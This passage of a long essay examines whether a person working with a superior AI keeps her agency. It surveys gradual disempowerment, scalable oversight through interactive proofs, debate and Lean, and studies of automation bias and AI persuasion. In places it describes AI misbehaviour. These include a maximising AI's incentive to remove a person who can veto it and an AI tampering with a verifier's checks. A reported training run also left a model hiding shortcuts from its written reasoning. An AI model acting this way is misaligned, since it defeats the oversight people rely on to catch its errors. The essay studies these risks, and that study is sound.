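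*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies, and it doesn't depend on an AI seizing power. It argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed people to take part. Once AI can do people's jobs better, decision-makers at every level will face pressure to involve fewer humans, and those who resist will eventually lose their places to those who don't. These pressures also reinforce each other. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, and companies that grow rich by replacing people can use their money to influence policy and public opinion.

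In October 2026 the idea reached a wider public through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), in which one researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem". Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, adds that people who let an AI plan and do everything have been nicknamed "meat proxies", a derogatory term that implies they are components. The evidence is more modest than the headlines. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) cites an MIT study of more than 20 companies that found employees moving into supervisory roles, but describes the broader loss of influence as a future possibility that nobody has measured. Employees in supervisory roles might direct the AI or merely approve whatever it produces.

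*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, observes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is already built into the scientist's case, because her AI is superior from the start. The amount of competition is less certain. A battery company with fast rivals can't ignore a slow step in its research, but a court that uses a jury doesn't lose its cases to a faster court.

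Where competition is strong, the bottleneck argument also counts against a lasting merger. If the scientist is part of the AI only because it keeps consulting her, the AI's superiority, which made her a component, will eventually give somebody a reason to remove her.

### Whether the person would survive

Someone who became part of a much larger mind might wonder whether she would still exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a simpler case, the fusion of two people into one, in a 1971 paper on personal identity and again in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. The new person would seem to remember both lives. Compatible desires could both survive, so if one person had wanted to visit Venice and the other Padua, the new person would want to visit both. Equally strong conflicting desires would cancel out, so a loyal Labour voter who fused with an equally loyal Conservative would become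 a floating voter. If one of the conflicting desires were stronger, it would survive in a weaker form.

The new person can't be identical to both of the originals, since they were different people. Parfit argued that this needn't be as bad as death, because what matters is psychological connection rather than identity. Psychological connection is the degree to which someone's memories, intentions and character carry over, and people often welcome changes to their own character. But fusion with a superior AI could be very lopsided. If the AI's aims were stronger than the scientist's, most conflicts would be resolved in its favor, yet on Parfit's account, much of her could still survive.

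Schneider is more worried. Her 2019 book *Artificial You* examines patternism, a view popular among people who hope to merge with AI. It holds that a person is a pattern of information processing and survives as long as the pattern continues. Schneider argues that this view gives them little reassurance, because enhancements radical enough to make someone superintelligent might change the pattern so much that the result would be somebody else. People who think a person is essentially a living brain also have reason to worry if chips gradually replace it. In later lectures, Schneider adds that if machines can't be conscious, someone who has microchips put in the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness could lose some of it.

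Neither argument applies to the scientist at a terminal. In Parfit's case one mind replaces two, but the scientist leaves the session with her memories, desires and brain intact. Version B doesn't end her existence either, because its implant only carries the questions, answers and result. The danger comes from implants that take over the brain's own work or rapidly transform the brain. Surgery could therefore make an enormous difference to the person, but that difference would not be a reason to have it.

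Years at a terminal might gradually change the scientist until her younger self would scarcely recognise her values. A marriage or a religion can do the same. On Parfit's account, a later self can still be continuous with an earlier one through many overlapping connections, even if few direct connections remain. The scientist could lose much of her agency in this way without ceasing to exist.

### What a component can still do

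A part of a machine can still have power over the whole. A fuse, one of the cheapest parts of an electrical circuit, can shut the whole circuit down. Likewise, the scientist can reject the electrolyte even if she could never have designed it.

Her veto is limited, though, because if she turns down one compound, the AI chooses the next. Having a veto may also put her at risk. niplav argues that an AI trying to maximise some goal would have a strong incentive to remove a person who could override it, since she might stop it from fully achieving that goal. This depends on the AI being a maximiser, which niplav assumes throughout. A company would have a similar but weaker incentive to remove her if her vetoes kept delaying its products.

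A small part can also set the aims of a large system, as a thermostat does for a boiler. niplav describes an AI that shows a person possible outcomes, records how desirable she finds each one, and searches for ways to reach those she rates highest. She would be a component, but the whole system would serve her ends. In another of niplav's examples, designers identify the part of an AI most likely to develop bad goals, perhaps the long-term planner, and replace it with people who have brain implants. The machine would still do the short-term planning. These people would literally be components, but they would have the most important job in the system.

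These examples show that components can have power, but not that the scientist does. niplav doubts that the brain has a clear set of ultimate values, separate from its plans and habits, that an AI could read off. The AI would also choose which outcomes to show her. If it worked like the social media platforms Schneider describes, the outcomes it showed her today could affect which ones she rated highly next month, and it would then be pursuing aims it had helped to give her.

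But according to *Who's in Charge?*, deferring to an AI disempowers people only if it distorts their view of reality, leads them to value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or makes them act against their values. By this standard, the scientist could accept the AI's chemistry without question and not be disempowered, as long as the electrolyte was really the kind she wanted.

### Leaving a terminal

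The scientist can close her laptop and walk away, which no software module can do. This looks like the clearest difference between her and a component. It also seems to favour the terminal over the implant, since removing an implant takes another operation, although an implant could have an off switch.

But a person who can disconnect from an AI may still be unable to do without it. The taxi driver can turn off her app at any moment, but she can't find the station without it. Turner (2026), in *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability*, reports that MIT researchers found lower brain engagement in people who wrote with a language model, and that these people performed worse once they no longer had it. A study of writing can't show what would happen to a chemist over ten years. Still, a chemist who has stopped designing compounds herself may no longer be able to do the work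 if she disconnects.

Other people's choices can make leaving harder too. Schneider gives the example of an office that edits everything in Google Docs. When a colleague sends a document, an employee can't really opt out, because she has to get her work done. If every laboratory in the scientist's field used a superior AI, giving up her terminal might force her out of the profession, even if she had kept all her skills.

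Her freedom to leave also gives her little influence unless the AI needs her. She can bargain by threatening to go, as striking workers do, if the AI can't finish the electrolyte without her answers. But if it can finish almost 18 times faster without her, the work will continue after she leaves. Kulveit and colleagues fear that whole populations could lose influence in the same way, because their influence has depended on their economies and governments needing them.

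Dependence doesn't always lead to a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Most people couldn't supply their own drinking water, but they can vote for politicians who will regulate the water company. The paper reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Whether the scientist is disempowered in this sense depends less on whether she can close her laptop than on whether anyone, such as her employer, a regulator or a laboratory that still designs electrolytes without AI, could take the work away from the AI and continue it.

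## Whether a person can check the work of a more capable system

The scientist's power to reject the AI's electrolyte is little use if she can't tell a good electrolyte from a bad one. A weaker mind can sometimes check a stronger one with near certainty, even though a superior AI is presumably also better than she is at spotting mistakes. Computer scientists have worked out quite precisely when such checking is possible, but their results don't show how well people check in practice.

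### Why checking can be easier than finding

To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, a person could divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. If she is given the answer, 83 × 97, she can confirm it with one multiplication. This check works however capable or honest the source is, and whether it is a person or a machine.

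The gap in difficulty between multiplying two numbers and recovering them from their product grows quickly with their size. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by the school method takes 2,500 single-digit multiplications, which a patient person could do in a day. Recovering the two numbers by trying primes in turn could take more than 10⁴⁷ divisions. Better methods shorten the search enormously, but finding large factors remains far harder than multiplying them.

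A certificate is information that lets someone confirm an answer without repeating the search for it, such as two factors that multiply to give a large number. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly. If the two classes were the same, finding an answer would never be drastically harder than checking one.

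Most experts believe that P and NP differ, though nobody had proved it by late November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they differ at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 after AI systems refuted a related conjecture, then raised it by a point after they proved another.

Certificates work best for claims that something exists. If the AI says that its compound stays liquid at −50 °C, the scientist can cool a sample and look. If it says that no cheaper compound would do the job, she has no single sample to test, because she would have to rule out every cheaper compound. A person can check some claims of this kind by questioning the AI, even when no short certificate is known.

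### Questioning a prover of unlimited power

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced interactive proofs. To check a claim, a verifier with ordinary computing power questions a prover with unlimited power. The verifier doesn't trust the prover, and she may choose her questions at random. If the claim is true, an honest prover must be able to convince her. If it is false, no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing her.

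A simple example uses graphs, which are sets of numbered dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the dots of one can turn it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, with two lines meeting at every dot, but they aren't isomorphic because the hexagon is in one piece. Differences between larger graphs can be much harder to see, and 20 dots can be renumbered in about 2.4 quintillion ways.

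Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier can test the claim like this:

1. She tosses a coin, without showing it to the prover, to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renumbers the dots of the chosen graph at random and sends the prover the result.
3. The prover has to say which graph she started from.

If the graphs really differ, a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell which one was renumbered. But if they are isomorphic, the renumbered graph could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess and will be right half the time. Its chance of passing every round halves with each round, falling to one in 1,024 after ten rounds and one in 1,048,576 after twenty.

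That last figure is also the number of patterns that the scientist's twenty answers can form. Here, though, the person asks the questions, while in the scientist's session the machine does. The verifier also knows the right answer to every question before she asks it, since she tossed the coin, so she learns only that the prover can produce the answers. She ends up almost certain that the graphs differ, without knowing how.

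Ordinary software can compare most graphs directly, so this protocol matters because its approach extends to much harder problems. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a new way to build interactive proofs, and Adi Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed longer than the age of the universe. A verifier with a few hours could therefore, in principle, check the answer to a question that she could not have settled in a billion years, such as whether the first player can always win a certain kind of board game with a limited number of moves.

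The method turns the claim into a series of statements about polynomials, which are expressions such as *x*³ + 2*x* − 5. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three values of *x*. If the prover supplies a false polynomial and the verifier tests it at a value picked at random from a million, it passes with a probability of at most three in a million. Over a hundred such rounds, the prover's total chance of deceiving her is at most 0.03 per cent.

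The protocol protects the verifier against false claims however powerful the prover is, but it guarantees that a true claim will convince the verifier only if the prover has enormous computing power. Even a superior AI might know that no cheaper electrolyte exists and still be unable to carry out its side of the protocol.

### What the guarantee depends on

The verifier in the graph protocol must keep her coin tosses secret. If the prover can see the tosses, it can name the right graph every time, even when the two graphs are isomorphic. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that in other protocols the verifier can reveal each random choice once she has made it. Even then, the prover must not be able to predict the choice before committing to an answer.

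People who try to make such choices at random in their heads tend to fall into patterns, which a superior AI might learn, so the scientist would do better to toss a coin. At a terminal that is enough, as long as no camera can see the coin. But if she had an implant that read more of her brain than version B allows, the AI might detect how the coin had landed as soon as she looked at it. She could prevent this by having a separate computer make the choice and hide it from her until the AI had answered. Still, the direct access to thoughts that advocates of implants hope for would threaten her ability to keep these choices secret, which is one of the few advantages a weaker mind has over a stronger one.

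The guarantee also assumes that the prover can influence the verifier only through its answers. An AI that could alter the verifier's checking software, or persuade her to stop after three rounds, could bypass the protocol.

A more serious limit is that the claim must have an exact formal statement. "These two graphs are not isomorphic" has one, but "this is a good plan" doesn't. The AI's claims about the electrolyte vary widely in this respect:

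| What the AI claims | How the scientist could check it |
|---|---|
| The compound stays liquid at −50 °C | Cool a sample |
| The predicted energy follows from the stated equations | Have separate software verify the calculation |
| The battery will survive ten winters | Age it artificially, which might miss a slow reaction |
| No cheaper compound would do as well | No practical test, unless she can define "compound" and "as well" exactly |
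| This is the right compromise between price and battery life | No test, because it depends on what she wants |

No advance in computing would remove the difficulty in the last row. Better computers could help her work out the consequences of each compromise, but she would still have to decide which consequences she preferred.

### Setting one AI against another

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, tried to extend this kind of checking to ordinary language. In their 2018 paper *AI safety via debate*, two AIs defend opposing answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a human judge decides which AI wins.

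The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Suppose an AI's case for the electrolyte's safety has a million steps, and the AI can summarise it as ten claims, each claim as ten smaller ones, and so on. The opposing AI picks the claim it thinks is false, then the weakest part of that claim, and after six choices the debate is down to a single step. The scientist might be able to judge this step herself, for example whether a simulation assumed a pure solvent when the real one contains water. Irving and his co-authors showed that with ideal debaters, a judge who can only do quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE. Interactive proofs cover the same range, but the judge of a debate doesn't have to toss coins, because the opponent looks for the error.

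Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose, which isn't always true. A dishonest debater might build a long argument that contains a mistake, and the honest one might know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in a 2025 paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their version, one AI splits a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The first AI can then dispute an estimate, and the debate continues on that point. They proved that an honest AI can win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences between the estimates.

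Experiments give debate some support. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had AIs debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. But the debaters could quote passages that software had checked against the story, and the judges lacked information rather than ability. The scientist, however, might have all the AI's data and still be unable to follow its chemistry.

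*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a weaker overseer can check a stronger AI, using ability ratings like those of chess players. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent would expect to take about ten points out of eleven. At that gap, the overseer succeeded in about 52 per cent of debates, but in only 10 per cent of games about finding hidden flaws in computer code. Debate helped more than the alternatives, but the overseer still failed about half the time, and a superior AI could be much more than 400 points ahead.

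### Lean and the proofs of 2026

A superior AI's work is easiest to check in mathematics, because mathematicians can state their claims exactly. With a proof checker such as Lean, a person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a fairly small program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts this program only has to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what it should. The proof is then a certificate like 83 × 97, but much longer.

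*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November in four pages on his website and published the Lean version the same day. Reading its 17.4 million lines at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than 600 days. Lean can check the proof, so nobody has to read those lines to know that the theorem is true.

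Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another three days later. Both proofs concern two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids follow the same pattern, and a 20-by-20 grid involves 2.4 quintillion products. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the determinant has shortcuts, but changing the minus signs to plus signs makes a big difference. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method could compute the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* grid with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. Anthropic's proof shows that this number must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3),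 which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. OpenAI's result is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Fortnow and three colleagues also used the permanent in 1990 to demonstrate their new kind of interactive proof. A prover can convince a verifier of a permanent's value even if the verifier cannot calculate it quickly.

Aaronson wrote about the two proofs the next day. He called the Lean versions a guarantee "considerably beyond what we'd normally demand" of a journal paper. He also said he understood little so far, except that both proofs seemed to compress something and then apply diagonalisation, a very old technique. A leading expert could therefore be sure of the theorem before he could explain why it was true.

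People have understood some of this year's other AI proofs much better:

| Result | How people know it is true | How well people understood the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean | Aaronson expects the ideas to take years to reconstruct |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Lean | Apparently nobody understood it when OpenAI released it |
| VP ≠ VNP | Lean, for two separate proofs | Experts had a rough idea of the method within a day |
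| Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths | Lean, and the two authors' own reading | The authors simplified and strengthened it |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Lean | Experts went through it and understood it |
| Faster algorithm for minimum spanning trees | The three authors' own checking | The authors simplified and clarified it |

Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper lowers the exponent in the running time of 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero, from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1 per cent of the steps, considering only the exponent. The saving is too small to matter in practice, but the result is important because many computer scientists had assumed that no such improvement was possible and had based other conclusions on that assumption. Most of the result's value therefore lies in what people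 can learn from it, and the two authors added to that value by simplifying it.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. A system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of its search. Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that experts had worked through the proof in addition to having the Lean certificate. He also quotes Sanjeev Khanna and two co-authors, who worked on finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They said that AI generated their main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

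Checking the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, went less smoothly. OpenAI released the proof in October as one of 372 results. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, says that the paper is impossible to read without the help of AI. It reminded her of something written by a person on psychedelics, and it cited earlier work without explaining how the proof got round known obstacles. When she asked an OpenAI model to state clearly what one part of the construction achieved, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered all over the paper.

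Many people will probably come to understand an AI's Lean-checked proofs by reading the AI's own explanations, and this can work well. But Lean certifies only the theorem, not the explanation. If the explanation is subtly wrong, the reader may come away with a false idea of why a true theorem holds.

### Reading the AI's reasoning

Outside mathematics, where there is often nothing like Lean, the scientist might try to check the AI by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Google's October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* gives a reason for caution. In one training run, the company accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who checked the model only by reading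 its reasoning would have thought its behaviour had improved.

This was a mistake in one training run, and Google reported it to explain why it doesn't normally penalise what models write in their reasoning. The mistake still shows that a written account can leave out what the AI did. The scientist's freezer doesn't have this weakness, and neither does a Lean proof, because Lean never uses the AI's account of how it found the proof.

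### Understanding the proof and choosing the question

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, presents a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, which they consider the main goal. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. An AI can produce the solution without the rest of this process, and the medallists fear that a large number of true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

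Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the declaration in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but says that what counts as understanding changes. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large family of mathematical structures, fills thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it. An AI's proof may also take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argues for protecting people's ability to understand mathematics, not for leaving problems unsolved so that people can keep working as they always have.

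The three positions agree that understanding is worth having in addition to the certificate, and differ mainly over whether the rush of AI results will help people get it. Nguyen's comparison is a little generous to AI. No one person could hold the whole classification in mind, but people had written all of its parts, and somebody could explain each one. In October, most of OpenAI's 372 results had nobody who could explain them.

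Understanding also makes a practical difference. A scientist who knows only that her electrolyte works can manufacture it. But if one ingredient doubles in price, she can't tell which substitutes would be safe, because she doesn't know what the ingredient does. She has to go back to the AI, whereas a colleague who understands why the electrolyte works might be able to find a substitute herself.

*No. 031* (Leo Torres, 2026) describes a public project in which mathematicians revise OpenAI's write-ups, filling in missing citations and clarifying proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that students at the California Institute of Technology had planned a contest in which teams would use AI to solve open problems in 40 hours, but changed the task to finding new proofs of old results after thousands of people signed a letter of protest. One of the students, Brian Zhao, began listing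 proofs that are long and hard to understand, including one that takes up an entire 1963 issue of a journal.

Choosing a question is separate from certifying or understanding its answer. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 and Valiant's conjecture dates from the 1970s, so the AI systems that proved them were answering questions people had chosen long before. In May, The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026) covered a symposium where speakers roughly agreed that defining the right concepts, understanding why proofs work and deciding which questions matter were still jobs for humans. The Unique Games proof soon cast doubt on the first of these. It uses a new way of encoding information that Moshkovitz called "alien craziness", which suggests that AI can now define useful concepts too, even if people find them ugly.

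People may also lose control over which questions to study without any AI taking it from them. One concern raised in the *Leiden Declaration*, which mathematicians issued in June, is that mathematics risks losing its autonomy when commercial interests or technical feasibility shape the direction of research (as summarised by Leiden University, 2026). By publishing 372 results in one day, OpenAI also influenced what many mathematicians would spend the following months trying to understand.

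### Who counts as the author

An author's name on a mathematics paper used to show who had found the result, who could explain it and who would answer for it if it was wrong. AI has separated these roles, and mathematicians disagree about which matters most. The question now affects many papers. Tara Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging help from AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. In August, 6 per cent of new papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

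The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, treats AI as a tool and holds human researchers fully responsible for their papers. Fortnow's *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that most publishers take a similar position because an AI can't take responsibility. But Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. A company can answer for a mistake, but its signature doesn't mean that anyone there understands the proof.

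Some mathematicians refused to sign the Leiden Declaration because they would sometimes credit an AI that had generated a valid proof. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* replies that reserving authorship for humans is a political position and doesn't follow logically from the concept of an author. That seems right, so establishing who did the work won't settle the dispute.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) suggests crediting people only for what standard AI tools could not have done, such as choosing the problem, creating a concept or taking responsibility. By this rule, the scientist would get no credit for the chemistry, even if she had done some of it by hand. She would get credit for wanting a battery that survives very cold winters, and perhaps for remembering what happened to the sensor last March.

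### A veto over false claims

If chemistry had its own version of Lean that could verify everything the AI says about the electrolyte, the scientist could trust the checker instead of the AI. This would ease the dilemma of either examining each result herself or accepting it unexamined. The checker could stay the same for years, and other people could inspect it. It would work equally well in versions A and B, provided the AI couldn't tamper with it or with what she learned from it.

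She could then reject false claims, even from an AI far more capable than she is. But the AI could make only true claims and still give her an electrolyte she wouldn't have wanted. It might prove that its compound is the cheapest that meets a certain safety standard, when she would have set a higher one. It might also never mention that making the compound uses a lot of water. Every claim would pass the check, so she would approve the compound without knowing there had been a choice to make.

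To protect her aims as well, the scientist would have to decide for herself what the compound must do and ask about whatever the AI had left out. But the AI asks all the questions in her session, unlike in an interactive proof, where the weaker party asks them.

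## What people do when they are asked to check an AI

A freezer or a proof checker can expose a false claim only if somebody uses it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft and watch its gauges, which were accurate and always in plain view. Some students also had a computer aid that usually warned them when a gauge needed attention. When the aid failed to warn them, these students responded to 59 per cent of the events, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students did it about two times in three.

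Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated systems automation bias. The early research was on alarms and autopilots, which don't give reasons for their outputs. A language model can give reasons for its answer, which the user can check, but those reasons may also make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do with such answers, using short puzzles that tempt people into a mistake. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

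In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for those without it, although half of its answers were wrong.

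The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether a reason to be careful would help. One group received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

| Percentage of puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
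| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Rewards and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent, and slightly raised the share of right answers that they followed. So people can check better when they have a reason to and find out about their mistakes. But even with rewards and feedback, people did much worse with a faulty chatbot than with no chatbot.

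Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of the work but keeps thinking about the problem. Across all their experiments, which had 1,372 participants, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer followed it 73.2 per cent of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 19.7 per cent of the time, and in the remaining cases they rejected it but made a different mistake.

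The figure of 73.2 per cent probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of themselves, and more than half of the answers in the first experiment were wrong even without a chatbot. Someone who thinks "10 cents" and then reads "10 cents" from the chatbot has had a mistake confirmed, but may not have given up any judgement. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent correct is better evidence, because it shows that the chatbot misled people who would otherwise have been right. People consulted it on only about half of the puzzles, so its effect when they did was probably about twice this 14-point fall.

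Deadlines make people depend on the AI even more. In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Those who consulted the chatbot at least twice got 71.3 per cent of puzzles right when the chatbot was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. The scientist could face similar pressure if her ten minutes of thought were holding up an AI that needed 36 seconds.

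Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation, and Shaw and Nave add AI as a third system. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where they work, says they consider this third system as influential in today's decisions as the other two. Seven trick puzzles per person can't establish that. But surrender resembles the automatic endorsement that Clark and Chalmers required of Otto. Shaw and Nave also say that people may come to believe the AI's reasoning is their own. If so, the scientist could sincerely say "I got it" after using a terminal, because she had stopped noticing where the answer came from.

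### When the AI argues back

The chatbot in the earlier experiments was not told to persuade anyone, but Claude was in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz while either Claude or a person who could earn a bonus by succeeding tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude succeeded more often, whether it was arguing for the right answer or the wrong one.

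Asking for more evidence may not protect the person. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructing it in how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. If the scientist checks the AI by asking it for twenty facts about its electrolyte, the answers might be less reliable and still leave the scientist more convinced.

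Changing one's mind because of an AI isn't always a failure of judgement, though. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The model had answered each person's own reasons with evidence that was nearly always accurate. Giving way to the AI left these people with better-supported beliefs, so how often people give way can't by itself show whether they are exercising judgement.

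### Whether the pair beats the AI alone

If a person checks an AI well, the two together should be more accurate than the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI did better than people without one, but worse than the better of the two partners alone. Pairs tended to outperform both partners when the person was the better one, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Pairs also tended to do worse than the better partner on decisions, while results were more promising on tasks that involved creating something.

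These averages suggest that the scientist would make the results worse, because her approval is a decision and the AI is better at the chemistry than she is. Margondai and colleagues caution that most of the experiments predate today's language models, many used simple classifiers, and the results varied greatly between experiments.

Ethan Goh and colleagues later found something similar with a language model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), when they gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those with only their usual resources scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. That comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because the researchers had written GPT-4's instructions carefully, whereas the doctors wrote their own. Still, the doctors gained very little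 from a system that could have improved their scores a great deal, and on these cases they would probably have done better by trusting it more.

Chess shows how the human contribution can shrink as a machine improves. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. People call such pairs centaurs. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the computers. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (2023), Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch confirmed that playing with a computer rewarded different abilities from ordinary chess.

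But chess programs kept improving, until a person who overruled one was more likely to make a move worse than better. Top-level correspondence games, in which players may use programs and have days to think, now nearly always end in draws. The human may still choose an opening or decide how long the program should search, but adds little or nothing to its choice of moves.

The scientist has one advantage over the chess player, because someone still has to decide what counts as a good electrolyte, while the rules of chess already define winning.

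### When a check helps

A check can increase errors even if the checker is fairly good. Suppose the scientist corrects 40 per cent of the AI's errors but also wrongly overturns 3 per cent of its correct answers. If the AI gets 20 of every 1,000 answers wrong, she corrects 8 of these and misses 12, but she also spoils about 29 of the 980 correct answers. The total rises from 20 errors to about 41, or from 2 per cent to about 4.1 per cent.

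| AI's errors per 1,000 answers | Errors she misses | Correct answers she spoils | Total errors after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 29 | 41 |
| 70 | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| 200 | 120 | 24 | 144 |

Let *c* be the share of errors she catches and *f* the share of correct answers she wrongly overturns. Her check reduces the number of errors only if the AI's error rate is higher than *f*/(*c* + *f*), which here is 0.03/0.43, or about 7 per cent.

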